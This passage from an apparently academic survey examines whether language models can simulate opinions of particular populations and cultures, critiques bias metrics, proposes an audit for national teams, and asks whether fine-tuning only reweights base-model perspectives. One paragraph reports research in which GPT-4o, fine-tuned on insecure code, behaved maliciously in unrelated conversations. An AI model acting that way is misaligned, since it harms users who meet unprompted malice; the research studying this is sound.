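*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, a later paper from the same research group, asks whether such personas answer as members of a group would (deep binding) or as outsiders imagine they would (shallow binding). American partisans provide a good test because they misjudge each other in known ways, such as overestimating how willing the other party is to undermine democracy. A model that has learned about Republicans mostly from Democrats could get Republican views on taxes right and still fail this test. The shorter life stories and simpler prompts produced only shallow binding. Longer stories, in the form of interviews averaging 2,500 tokens, brought the distributions of answers up to 87 percent closer to the human ones. Length and consistency both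 mattered, and consistency was hard to maintain because base models tend to drift into contradictions, website code or credits for sound effects. *Anamnesis* (2026) has since turned the method into an open platform.

### Varied text and faithful text

Kang and colleagues tested models on conversation rather than opinion surveys, using seven pairs of base and tuned models and five collections of English dialogue, from Reddit threads to travel planning. Each model wrote a human participant's next turn eight times for each context. A score called MAUVE compares the resulting texts with what people wrote, and equals 1 if the two collections are indistinguishable. On Reddit and on two collections of chatbot conversations, the larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 and the tuned ones scored considerably lower. The base models' eight continuations also varied more in wording and meaning than the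 tuned models' did.

In one travel-planning exercise, each user has a private list of wishes, such as outdoor seating. When the assistant opened by asking how the user was doing, the human said they were fine, and so did the base model playing the user. The tuned model immediately asked for outdoor seating. Across the exercise, tuned models expressed three to seven times as many wishes per turn as people or base models did.

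A model needs this kind of variety to represent many people, but having it doesn't show that the model represents any of them. MAUVE compares whole collections, so the score wouldn't change if a model swapped the retired farmer's reply with the student's. Kang and colleagues also check whether a model gives human text about the same probability per token as its own output. Base models come close to this, unlike tuned models. But a program that picked tokens uniformly at random would pass perfectly, because it gives every text the same probability per token. Some of the conversations may also have been in the pretraining data, since they come from public datasets.

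In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested seven chat models and found that giving each simulated person a one-sentence occupation produced most of the available variety in opinions. Adding age, race, gender and location often added no variety, and with some models reduced it. Yao argues that a simulation has to cover the range of opinions to be faithful, but that covering it isn't enough. The experiment did not compare the simulated opinions with those of real teachers or nurses, and more varied opinions could be further from them.

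A tuned model can still guide a base model's replies without rewriting them. In what Kang and colleagues call a tandem model, the base model writes several candidate replies and a tuned model picks one. On the three collections scored with MAUVE, this kept nearly all of the base model's variety. In task-oriented dialogues, the order of requests and answers was closer to the human pattern than with either model alone. But if the tuned model keeps rejecting the same kinds of speaker, its preferences can return.

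Nearly all of the evidence that base models can speak as particular groups concerns Americans. The interviews by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the steering test and the life stories all used Pew's American panel, and the partisan studies are American too. The World Values Survey task in *Spectrum Tuning* covers other countries, but its published result pools the respondents. American party politics is close to the easiest possible case, because many people on the web state their party and argue about issues such as taxes. Kang and colleagues say it is an open question which populations pretraining over- or under-represents. Developers don't release the base versions of the strongest models, so outsiders can't test whether the range widens or narrows at that scale.

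## Does the range reach cultures with little text in the training data?

Americans write a large share of the web, which helps explain why base models can imitate them. Models have much less text to learn from when imitating a Trinidadian deciding who will look after an ageing mother. In the mixture account, a model can learn to portray a community during pretraining only if the training text contains enough evidence about how its members write, so the persona range should shrink where such text is scarce. A direct test would compare a base model's simulated Trinidadians with a survey of real ones, but such comparisons are rare. Much of the evidence concerns simpler things, such as which foods a model associates with a nationality.

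### Food and clothing in 110 cultures

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied such associations in OLMo-7B, an early base model of the OLMo family. They chose it because anyone can search its pretraining corpus, Dolma. The model completed sentences about a neighbour's food and clothing, such as "My neighbor is Mexican. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", 300 times per topic for each of 110 cultures. Another language model then picked out the foods and garments from the completions.

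The researchers then searched Dolma for the source of each item. A document counted as evidence linking biryani to India if it mentioned the two within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text OLMo-7B can take in at once, and mentioned India at least as often as all other cultures combined. Documents with somewhat fewer mentions of India also counted if the two words were at most two sentences apart. For an item $S$ and a culture $C$, the contribution score is

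$$\mathrm{CS}(S,C)=\frac{\text{documents linking } S \text{ to } C}{\text{all documents that mention } S}$$

An item counted as memorized for a culture if this score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the item's average across all the cultures for which the model produced it. Items the model produced for at least half of all cultures, such as chicken, rice and jeans, counted as generic.

| | Food | Clothing |
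| --- | --- | --- |
| Cultures with at least one memorized item (of 110) | 97 | 45 |
| Memorized items per culture, on average | about 11 | about 2 |
| Share of responses with memorized items | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Share of responses with generic items | 79.2% | 91.1% |

The model produced more memorized items for cultures that appear more often in Dolma, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Memorized dishes made up about 42 percent of the food responses for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad. The model also produced items from other cultures, such as kimonos for South Koreans and churrasco, a Brazilian barbecue, for Chileans. A culture's dishes appeared more often in responses for other cultures when more documents about food mentioned that culture (a correlation of 0.72).

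The zero for Trinidad may exaggerate the gap, because the test works badly for dishes that several countries share. If $k$ cultures have an equal claim to an item and the model produces it for $n$ cultures, the highest score that any of them can reach is

$$z_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

A dish that Trinidad shared equally with Guyana and Jamaica would reach a score of 2.6 only if the model also produced it for at least 21 other cultures. A looser rule applies to items produced for five cultures or fewer, but it assigns each one only to the culture with the highest score, which may well be a bigger neighbour.

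Generic answers aren't necessarily wrong. Most people in Trinidad and Mexico probably eat chicken and wear shirts, though the study had no data on how often. It did ask people born in eight countries whether the items belonged to their culture, and their answers agreed fairly well with the classification. But the eight were the US and seven countries, including Mexico, India and Ghana, with enough emigrants in the US for the researchers to recruit.

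The wording of the prompt also affects the result, because people seldom mention a neighbour's nationality if they share it. A sentence about a Mexican neighbour probably comes from someone who isn't Mexican, so the experiment mainly shows what outsiders would write about Mexicans. Dolma, a mostly English corpus, presumably contains a lot of such writing.

### Arab and Western words in Arabic sentences

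Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, started from sentences that Arabic speakers had posted on Twitter. They removed a name, dish, drink, place or similar word from each one and compared how likely a model was to fill the gap with an Arab or a Western item. In 250 of the sentences, only an Arab item makes sense, for example because the writer has just said that today's lunch is Arab. Another 378 sentences are neutral. With Arab items $a_i$, Western items $b_j$ and a sentence $t$, the cultural bias score is the share of pairs in which the Western item is more probable:

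$$\mathrm{CBS}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[p(b_j\mid t)>p(a_i\mid t)\right]$$

The 16 models in the study include multilingual base models such as mBERT, XLM-R and BLOOM, several base models trained only on Arabic, and some post-trained models. In the sentences that call for an Arab item, a good model should score close to 0 percent. The models scored between about 40 and 65 percent, roughly the same as in the neutral sentences. Naous and colleagues describe this as a preference for Western items. But a model that ignored the context and had no preference would score 50 percent, so the result is better evidence that the models failed to use the context than that they strongly favoured Western items.

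The score is also a poor guide to what a model would write. Suppose a model gives Arabic coffee a probability of 0.4 but ranks each of 49 rarer Arab drinks below every Western drink. It would score 98 percent, even though it would write "coffee" far more often than "whisky". In addition, models that only continue text received only the words before the gap, so they could not use any clue that came after it.

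Putting the word "Arab" in front of a sentence had little effect, but giving models a few examples of Arab items lowered the score for most of them. This resembles the American results, in which a life story brought a base model closer to real respondents than a short description did.

The researchers also looked for the source of the problem in six Arabic corpora. They trained a simple model on each that predicts a word by counting what followed the previous three words. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia had the most Western score, followed by those trained on international news and on web pages. The models trained on local news and tweets had the least Western scores. Many articles in Arabic Wikipedia are about Western subjects, and some Arabic web pages are probably machine translations from English, so text in a community's language may contain little about the community.

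Models don't always do better on more frequent words. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, extended the test to 58,086 items in both Arabic and English. Models chose Arab names and places more reliably when the same sentence was in English than in Arabic, but they did poorly on food and drink in both languages. The researchers also had models find the Arab item in a passage, and compared their accuracy with how often the item appears in a large web corpus. Accuracy was low for items with fewer than ten mentions, highest for those with between 1,000 and 100,000, and lower again for those with over a million.

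The most common Arab items are hard for models to recognize because many of them are also ordinary words. "Makloube", for example, is both a dish and the Arabic for "flipped". Western names seldom have this problem, because in Arabic they are only transliterations. In Arabic passages, the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B found 81 percent of Arab places and 96 percent of Western ones. In English passages, it found 99 percent of the Arab places and almost 100 percent of the Western ones. Accuracy was worst when the tokenizer stored the whole word as one token, and models with very large Arabic vocabularies had the most trouble with such words. A regional team that enlarges a model's vocabulary so that text takes fewer tokens could make some local names harder to recognize.

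Some of the apparent Western bias in Arabic therefore comes from the model misreading certain words rather than favouring Western culture. More Arabic text might not fix this if it mostly uses these words in their ordinary sense.

### Does a language bring its speakers' values with it?

The language of a prompt is strong evidence about who is writing. If base models used it fully, a question in Greek would get answers typical of Greeks, but the near-zero correlations Arora and colleagues found in older models show no sign of this. Choenni and colleagues also tested how stable such answers are by training the smallest mT5 on another 2,000 sentences of news, Wikipedia, Bible or Quran text, mostly in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. They kept the pretraining task, so the result was still a base model.

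Between 7 and 43 percent of the model's answers to the value questions changed, depending on the text and the languages. On average, only 14 percent of the changes were specific to one training language. In Tagalog, the answers moved closer to those of Germans, Pakistanis, Serbs and Vietnamese alike, which looks more like a general improvement than the adoption of anyone's values. The method records only which of two answer words is more probable, so a tiny shift in probability can count as a change. Still, a few thousand Korean sentences can hardly have taught the model much about Greek values, and answers that change this easily probably didn't reflect those values in the first place.

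For newer models, the evidence comes from post-trained versions. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 70B, on 63 survey questions in 11 languages, collecting 332,640 answers. The researchers asked the questions in each country's language, with and without an instruction to answer as a person from that country, and in English with the instruction. The table shows how well the differences between countries in the models' answers correlate with those in Hofstede's surveys, averaged over the ten models, for four of his six dimensions.

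| Dimension | Local language only | Local language, country named | English, country named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Achievement and success | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

Naming the country in English worked much better than asking in its language. One possible reason is that Hofstede's country scores are famous. English-language textbooks and management websites explain at length that Americans are more individualist than Chinese people, so a model told to answer as a Chinese person can draw on that description. If so, the last column measures what the models have learned about Hofstede's work more than how well they can answer as Chinese people would.

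Even with the country named, the models understated how much countries differ on controversial subjects. The researchers measured these differences with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the country averages divided by their mean. On whether abortion is justifiable, it was 0.45 for people, 0.07 for models with only the language changed, and 0.18 for models with the country named in English. Whatever the prompt, the models' answers were closest to those of the Netherlands, Germany, the US and Japan, four countries whose survey answers are very similar.

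*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared models' moral judgments in six languages. One of its datasets contains dilemmas that native speakers of each language had judged, so translation can't explain the differences in scores between languages. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement with those speakers, 13 open models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models had to reason step by step on request, so they were very probably post-trained versions.

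The low scores may have little to do with values. If Hindi speakers' verdicts on the dilemmas were evenly split between two options, a model that always gave the same verdict would score 0.33. The Hindi result could therefore come from a response habit like the bias towards the letter A. The models' explanations were more alike than their verdicts. In a separate analysis, Qwen3.5-27B reasoned mainly from consequences in five of the languages and from duty in Hindi.

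The team also searched the training data of OLMo-2-32B for phrases from the model's answers. Nearly all the matching documents were in the language of the answer, which is almost inevitable in a search for exact phrases. The documents matching the Chinese, Hindi and Russian answers came mostly from the corresponding parts of the world, so the model had seen some local text in these languages. However, the search included post-training data, and a matching phrase doesn't show that a document influenced the verdict.

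None of these three results is enough to answer the question for current base models. Post-training data are often mostly English, and training on them could weaken a link between language and speaker that the base model had learned. To find out whether a recent base model has such a link, researchers could prompt it in a dozen languages with passages written by local people rather than with instructions.

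### Knowing a norm without speaking as someone who holds it

Durmus and colleagues asked their post-trained model how someone from a named country would answer each survey question. On average, its answers moved towards those of people in that country, but on some questions they moved much too far. About 31 percent of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave this answer a probability of 0.8 percent when the prompt named no country and 73.9 percent when it named Russia, so an underestimate of 30 points became an overestimate of 43. The probability of "morally acceptable" fell to 0.5 percent, although 42.1 percent of Russians chose it.

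The model's written answer explained that Russians tend to hold conservative views and that Orthodox Christianity forbids sex outside marriage. In another example, it predicted that a Turkish person would let the government ban calls for violent protest, as 57 percent of Turks would. One reason it gave was that deference to authority is more common in Turkey than in Western democracies. A Turk who supports such a ban would be more likely to mention a riot they remember than deference to authority. When the researchers asked the same question in Turkish without naming a country, the model chose free speech.

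The use of the third person is weak evidence of an outsider's view here, since the prompt asked for a prediction about other people. But both explanations sound like a foreign observer's, as we would expect from a model that has learned about a country mainly from foreigners. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites work by Kharchenko and colleagues that raises the same possibility.

Outsiders usually write about a custom because it differs from their own. A travel guide might state that Vietnamese families look after their parents at home. People who live by this custom rarely state it. A son might write to his sister that he has cleared the small room and that it's her turn to pay for the medicine, or complain to strangers online that his wife never agreed to the arrangement. Such writers take the norm for granted, and their texts show who resents it, who avoids it and which excuses people accept.

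Training on the travel guide makes a model more likely to produce sentences like the guide's. The model can then pass a quiz about Vietnamese customs, but the guide doesn't show what the son would write next or how many families do something else. Suppose that 70 percent of a community would take an ageing mother in, and that 95 percent of foreign articles describe the custom as if everyone followed it. A model that had seen only the articles might have 95 percent of its simulated community members take her in, which gets the majority view right but leaves out most of the people who disagree.

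The language of a text and the nationality of its author don't reliably show whether it is insider text. Arabic Wikipedia has many articles on Western subjects, and a tourist board writes about its own country for foreigners. Insider text also has gaps, because the members of a community who post online may be younger, richer or more urban than the rest.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, fine-tuned models so that the probabilities they gave to answer options matched each country's results in an international survey. This predicted results substantially better than other methods, even for countries, questions and a whole survey left out of the training. But the best models still struggled, especially with new questions. For a new country, a model can probably draw on a similar country's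 answers to the same question, but for a new question the training data has no answers from any country. These results come from fine-tuned models, so they don't show what a base model can do. The models were also trained to predict national percentages, which a model could do perfectly without being able to write the son's letter.

Russia and Trinidad illustrate two different problems. The web contains a lot of text about Russia and by Russians, but when the prompt named their country, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested portrayed Russians as far more conservative about sex outside marriage than they are. Even its answers in Russian were closer to those of people in the US and Canada than to those of Russians. OLMo-7B lacked even an outsider's knowledge of Trinidad, at least of its food, and with so few associations to draw on, it would probably portray a Trinidadian as a generic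 English speaker. More text of almost any kind might help with Trinidad, but more articles about Russian conservatism could make the caricature of Russians worse.

The comparison mixes a post-trained model with a base model. Post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups of Americans, while base models understated them, so a base model might portray Russians better. Nobody appears to have tested either kind of model on Trinidadian values.

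### Auditing a foreign base model

A national team can run such a test for its own population before it commits to a base model. For example, a team in Cambodia choosing between two foreign models for Khmer speakers would need the base versions of both, individual answers from a national survey, and a few dozen local readers. The precautions described earlier for survey questions also apply.

1. **Choose the questions and baselines.** The team picks about 60 questions on which Cambodians disagree with each other or differ from Americans and from their larger neighbours. It splits the human respondents at random and compares the two halves, which gives the best match that a model could realistically reach. The answers of Americans, Thais and Vietnamese serve as further baselines. A few questions should be new, since a model may have seen the published results of old ones.
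2. **Test associations in Khmer and English.** As Naous and colleagues did, the team takes sentences from local social media and removes a name, dish or place. It should compare the total probability of local and foreign items, because counting pairs gives rare words too much influence. Local words with a second everyday meaning belong in a separate group.
3. **Vary the evidence about the speaker.** The base model answers the survey questions in a free-text interview under four conditions: with no clue, with the country named, in Khmer without the country, and after passages that Cambodians wrote about their own lives. The team lengthens these passages step by step. With 400 usable replies per question, the standard error of a share is at most $\sqrt{0.25/400}$, or 2.5 percentage points.
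4. **Look for caricature.** The team checks whether the simulated Cambodians agree with each other more than real ones do, and whether differences between old and young people, or between the capital and the provinces, are as large as in the survey.
5. **Have local people read the results.** Readers get a mixture of real and generated first-person texts, for instance about a mother who can no longer live alone. They mark each one as written by a local person or not, and note what gave it away. The real texts must be unpublished, so that the model can't have memorized them.

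Different patterns of results call for different decisions:

| Result | Likely problem | What it means for the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor match by default, good after a few passages | Low persona weight | A usable base whose defaults need changing |
| Right majorities, too little disagreement, readers notice a foreign tone | Portrayal learned from outsiders | Prefer a base with more text by Cambodians, or plan to collect some |
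| Good in English, poor in Khmer | Weak language skills or an unsuitable tokenizer | Test again after some extra training in Khmer |
| Poor in every condition, however long the passages | Little usable text about the community | Choose another base or budget for a large new corpus |

The survey is the hardest part for a team to replace. If a country has no recent survey, a model like that of Cao and colleagues could fill some gaps with predictions based on similar countries. Using those predictions as the standard would be circular, though, because they may contain the same outsider's view that the audit is meant to detect. A short survey that asks a thousand people the 60 questions in their own language would be safer.

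## Can fine-tuning bring out only what the base model already contains?

Suppose an audit shows that a base model portrays Cambodians poorly however much context it gets. Whether a team can repair this by fine-tuning depends on the selection claim, which rests on a short argument:

1. A base model gets its perspectives from its pretraining text.
2. Fine-tuning only changes how much probability the model gives to each of those perspectives.
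3. A perspective with no probability still has none after reweighting.
4. Fine-tuning therefore can't make a model write from a perspective that its pretraining text didn't supply.

The first step is close to true by definition, although a model may also combine things it learned separately, and the third step is arithmetic. So the argument depends mainly on whether fine-tuning only reweights and whether any perspective has a probability of zero.

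### A thousand examples

The best-known support for the second step is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that later training mostly teaches the model which formats, among those it already knows, to use with users. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter Llama base model on only 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves, in the style of a helpful assistant.

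People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and at least as good as the answer from DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65 percent. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. These results suggest that a strong base model needs little data to learn an assistant's manner.

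This is weak evidence about perspectives, though. The raters judged how good the answers were, and nobody checked whether LIMA could portray a kind of person that the base model couldn't. Also, showing that a small dataset is enough to teach one behaviour doesn't show that no dataset could teach another.

*The persona selection model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, applies a similar idea to characters. Some of its evidence comes from inside the models. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, it also behaved maliciously in unrelated conversations. The internal feature that most strongly controlled this change was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. So the fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a kind of character already represented in the model. Marks et al. warn that features carried over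 from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make such evidence look stronger than it is. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objects that the paper's supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily, and asks for predictions made in advance.

The post describes a strict form of the selection claim, called "fine-tuning = conditioning", in which each training example is only evidence about who is speaking, and judges it somewhat too strong. In one of its experiments, a user's message describes two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and a harmful one that it doesn't, and says the user will flip a coin to choose between them. The text stops just before the result. In one version, the post-trained model continued with the outcome that leads to the preferred task 88 percent of the time, and with the other outcome 1 percent of the time. Its base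 model typically gave each about 50 percent. Learning more about the assistant's character shouldn't affect a coin that the user flips, so post-training must have done something besides selecting a character.

Marks and colleagues also think post-training can probably teach new behaviours from scratch, and they cite studies on both sides. In one, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining data. In another, small pretrained models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire a new ability.

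### What it costs to select a rare persona

Preference optimization is the stage that best fits the idea of reweighting. Its ideal result, given earlier, is the starting model's probability for each text $y$, multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled. A text with zero probability under the starting model therefore stays at zero for any finite reward. But as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*, language models give every finite text a positive probability, because the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities never gives a token exactly zero. Any base model gives some probability to an authentic letter from a Trinidadian grandmother, and to a page of gibberish. The argument from zero probability therefore never strictly applies, and the practical question is how improbable a perspective can be before training fails to reach it.

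In the mixture account, this has a simple answer for a persona that is rare but accurately portrayed. Suppose the persona has weight $w$ and writes text $y$ with probability $p_k(y)$. The whole model's probability for that text, $p(y)$, is at least $w\,p_k(y)$, because the persona contributes that much on its own. If fine-tuning makes the model write only as this persona, the divergence from the starting model is

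$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_k\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_k}\left[\ln\frac{p_k(y)}{p(y)}\right]\le\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The last column of the table gives the chance, $1-(1-w)^{10{,}000}$, that the persona appears at least once in 10,000 texts from the model.

| Persona weight | Largest possible divergence | Same in bits | Appears in 10,000 samples |
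| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | 6.6 | almost certainly |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 nats | 13.3 | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 19.9 | 1% |

Selecting even the one-in-a-million persona for a whole response takes no more information in total than 20 coin flips provide. To raise that persona to even odds, its texts need a reward advantage of $13.8\beta$ over all other texts, which is only 1.4 points when $\beta=0.1$.

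In practice, reinforcement learning can fail to bring out a rare persona, because it rewards texts that the model itself writes and the persona may never appear in them. If a persona appears in one of every million samples, there is about a 99% chance that it won't appear in a run of 10,000. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the developers supply the texts.

### Missing content

Selecting a persona doesn't help if the model portrays it wrongly. In the earlier example of the ageing mother, giving the badly portrayed community all the weight brings the probability of taking her in to only 0.35, when it should be 0.9.

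The formula for preference optimization applies to individual texts, however, not to personas. A reward for texts in which the family takes the mother in could raise 0.35 to 0.9 at a cost of only about 0.66 nats:

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.35}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.65}\approx 0.66$$

So the mathematics doesn't prevent fine-tuning from correcting a portrayal. But whoever sets the reward has to supply the correction, because nothing in the base model indicates that 0.9 is right. The reward also covers only this question, so it contains no information about how the same families think about inheritance or the police.

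The shortfall in log-probability grows quickly when a text depends on many details that the base model predicts poorly. Suppose a real letter contains 50 local details, and the base model gives the right words for each one a tenth of the probability they should have. The total shortfall is $50\ln 10$, or about 115 nats, the same as for a persona with a weight of one in $10^{50}$, so no practical amount of sampling would find such a letter.

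Rarity and missing content therefore affect a model's predictions differently. A rare persona adds at most $\ln(1/w)$ to the loss over the whole text, and most of that comes early, before the text has given enough evidence of who is writing. Missing content adds more loss at every new detail. A team could look for this difference by comparing a base model's predictions on unpublished local texts with those of a copy trained further on other texts from the same community. If the copy predicts only the opening lines better, the base model mainly gave the persona too little weight. If the copy's advantage keeps growing to the end, the base model lacked some of the content.

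### Tests on mathematics and other skills

Researchers have mostly used mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, to test whether post-training only selects from what the base model can already do. Wu and colleagues checked which questions models could solve at least once in many attempts, often thousands, before and after reinforcement learning. In six comparisons, the trained models could still solve 93 to 99 percent of the questions their starting models had solved, and at most 2 percent of the questions they solved were ones the starting model had not. The trained models lost more questions than they gained in every comparison; one model gained 48 and lost 175.

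The training still made the models much more reliable. On a set of graph-colouring puzzles, one trained model was right on its first attempt 96 percent of the time, against 12 percent for its starting model, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. The training seems to have selected solutions that the starting model could already produce. That starting model had already been through some post-training, though, so the result describes what reinforcement learning adds, not everything that happens after pretraining.

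Wu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one mathematics dataset, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The number of questions the model could solve in 256 attempts stayed the same or rose on all six benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning, but fell on four of them after reinforcement learning. This is as expected if reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already produces, while supervised examples can also show it something else. It doesn't prove that the model learned anything absent from pretraining, because a solution that doesn't appear in 256 attempts may be very rare rather than missing.

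Researchers can know what a base model contains if they build it themselves. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems. The problems had the same underlying structure but different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. One setting was rare in pretraining and appeared only in the simplest problems. The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half of them in the rare setting and many much harder.

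Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the models' skills to the rare setting when that setting made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. At 1 percent it succeeded, even on problems with 20 arithmetic steps, although the pretraining data included only two-step problems in that setting. The models could evidently combine a little knowledge of the setting with skills they had learned elsewhere.

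This is the clearest evidence for a version of the selection claim, but the 1 percent isn't a threshold for cultures. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters. In a run of that size, 1 percent would be about 100 million tokens. Gujarati makes up only 0.0127 percent of Common Crawl's pages, but that share of a 36-trillion-token corpus would be 4.6 billion tokens. A community's outlook also involves more than the setting of a problem whose solution is the same everywhere.

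In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a stage of continued pretraining before reinforcement learning while keeping total computation fixed. On the hardest problems, this outperformed reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent. Continued pretraining can thus make it possible for later training to teach a task, at least in these small models.

### How short can the instructions be?

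Much of the dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from the vagueness of "already contains." *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned a pretrained model on either 1,000 general examples in LIMA's style or 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as school mathematics. The task-specific examples worked far better. This could mean either that fine-tuning teaches more than style or that task-specific examples are better at bringing out a skill the model already has.

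Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the yes-or-no question with a measurement. For a task $T$ and a required score $\delta$, they consider all programs $P$ that may use the model's parameters $\theta$, and define the task's complexity as the length of the shortest one that succeeds:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

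The program can include a prompt, training examples or small changes to the parameters, all compressed as far as possible. If a short program is enough for a task that would be very complex without the model, then most of the necessary information was already in the model. Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit.

For three base models, these limits were often very low. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score on a test of school mathematics to 72.2 percent. None of the three models had scored above 29.6 percent unaided. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4. The best results took far more information. SmolLM3 3B, the smallest model, kept improving at mathematics until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. How much a base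 model already contains therefore depends on the level of performance required. A base model might need only a few hundred bytes to give a passable imitation of a Cambodian, but far more to convince Cambodians.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't test cultural tasks. A survey could be a misleading test, because a short program could contain all the results. Suppose a survey has 60 questions with four options each. The percentages choosing three of the options determine the fourth, and seven bits are enough to store each percentage to the nearest point. The results therefore take 60 × 3 × 7 = 1,260 bits, less than a third of the length of the mathematics program. With such a program, a model that knew nothing about Cambodia would appear to contain the country's perspective. The test would need new questions or open-ended writing, where a short program couldn't list the answers in advance.

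### New facts

Supervised fine-tuning is still next-token prediction, so nothing in the procedure restricts it to reweighting. If developers "fine-tuned" a network with random parameters on trillions of tokens, they would be pretraining it. The second step of the argument can therefore be true only as a generalization about fine-tuning of ordinary size. It is best tested with facts, because researchers can check whether a model knew them before fine-tuning.

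Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a pretrained model on questions and answers, some of which matched what it already knew and some of which didn't. The model learned the new facts more slowly but eventually learned them, and as it did, it became more likely to give false answers about other things. Fine-tuning can therefore add content, which contradicts the second step as it stands, but it does so inefficiently and with this side effect. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes later research similarly, saying that fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities and that forcing in new knowledge at this stage makes hallucination worse.

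One precaution is to fine-tune only on information the base model already contains. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) divides the claims in training answers into those known and unknown to the base model. This is meant to reduce the pressure on the tuned model to make claims that the base model can't support. One such approach replaces the human-written answers with the base model's own. But the paper acknowledges that these answers may repeat any false beliefs the base model has.

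For a community that the base model has learned about mainly from outsiders, this precaution would preserve the problem. For example, if the model has learned that everyone there looks after their parents at home, a letter from a son whose wife refused to do so would count as unsupported. If the team includes such letters anyway, it may get a cultural version of the side effect, in which a model that has learned to mention local festivals and family quarrels with confidence starts to invent them. None of these studies tested for this, but local readers could check by marking invented customs in the model's writing.

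Fine-tuning can create a new persona from what the base model has already learned. *The persona selection model* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, which it had already learned, though the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Similarly, a model that has learned Caribbean English, Hindu family customs and the worries of old people might learn from a few documents to write as a Hindu grandmother in Trinidad, even if its pretraining data included nothing written by one. Whether the base model already contained her perspective depends on whether one counts whole personas or their parts.

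### Evidence on cultural training

Direct tests with cultural material are few and hard to interpret. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of a model for each of ten cultures, defined by language and region. It trained each copy on World Values Survey answers, then tested how well the copy recognized texts that annotators had labelled offensive. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning raised the average score from 23.8 to 27.2 out of 100, but the share of unusable answers also fell, from 20 to 15 percent, so part of the gain probably came from following instructions better. The instruction-tuned version got slightly worse.

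They also measured whether each version did best on its own culture. If $M_{i,j}$ is the score of the version for culture $i$ on the test for culture $j$, their measure of distinctiveness is

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

The measure equals 1 if every version is the best one for its own culture. With survey data alone, the instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.76. Adding short stories about local norms raised this to 0.89 and raised the scores of instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen by 0.02 each. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that narratives make the versions more distinct than survey data alone does. Their results support this for the stories, but adding Wikipedia articles instead raised the score for only one of the three models, and combining all three sources raised it for none.

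$D$ would also be 1 if all ten versions were identical, because they would tie for best on every test. A high value can therefore mean either that fine-tuning produced ten different perspectives or that it changed nothing. To tell these two cases apart, one would also need to know how much worse each version does on the other cultures' tests.

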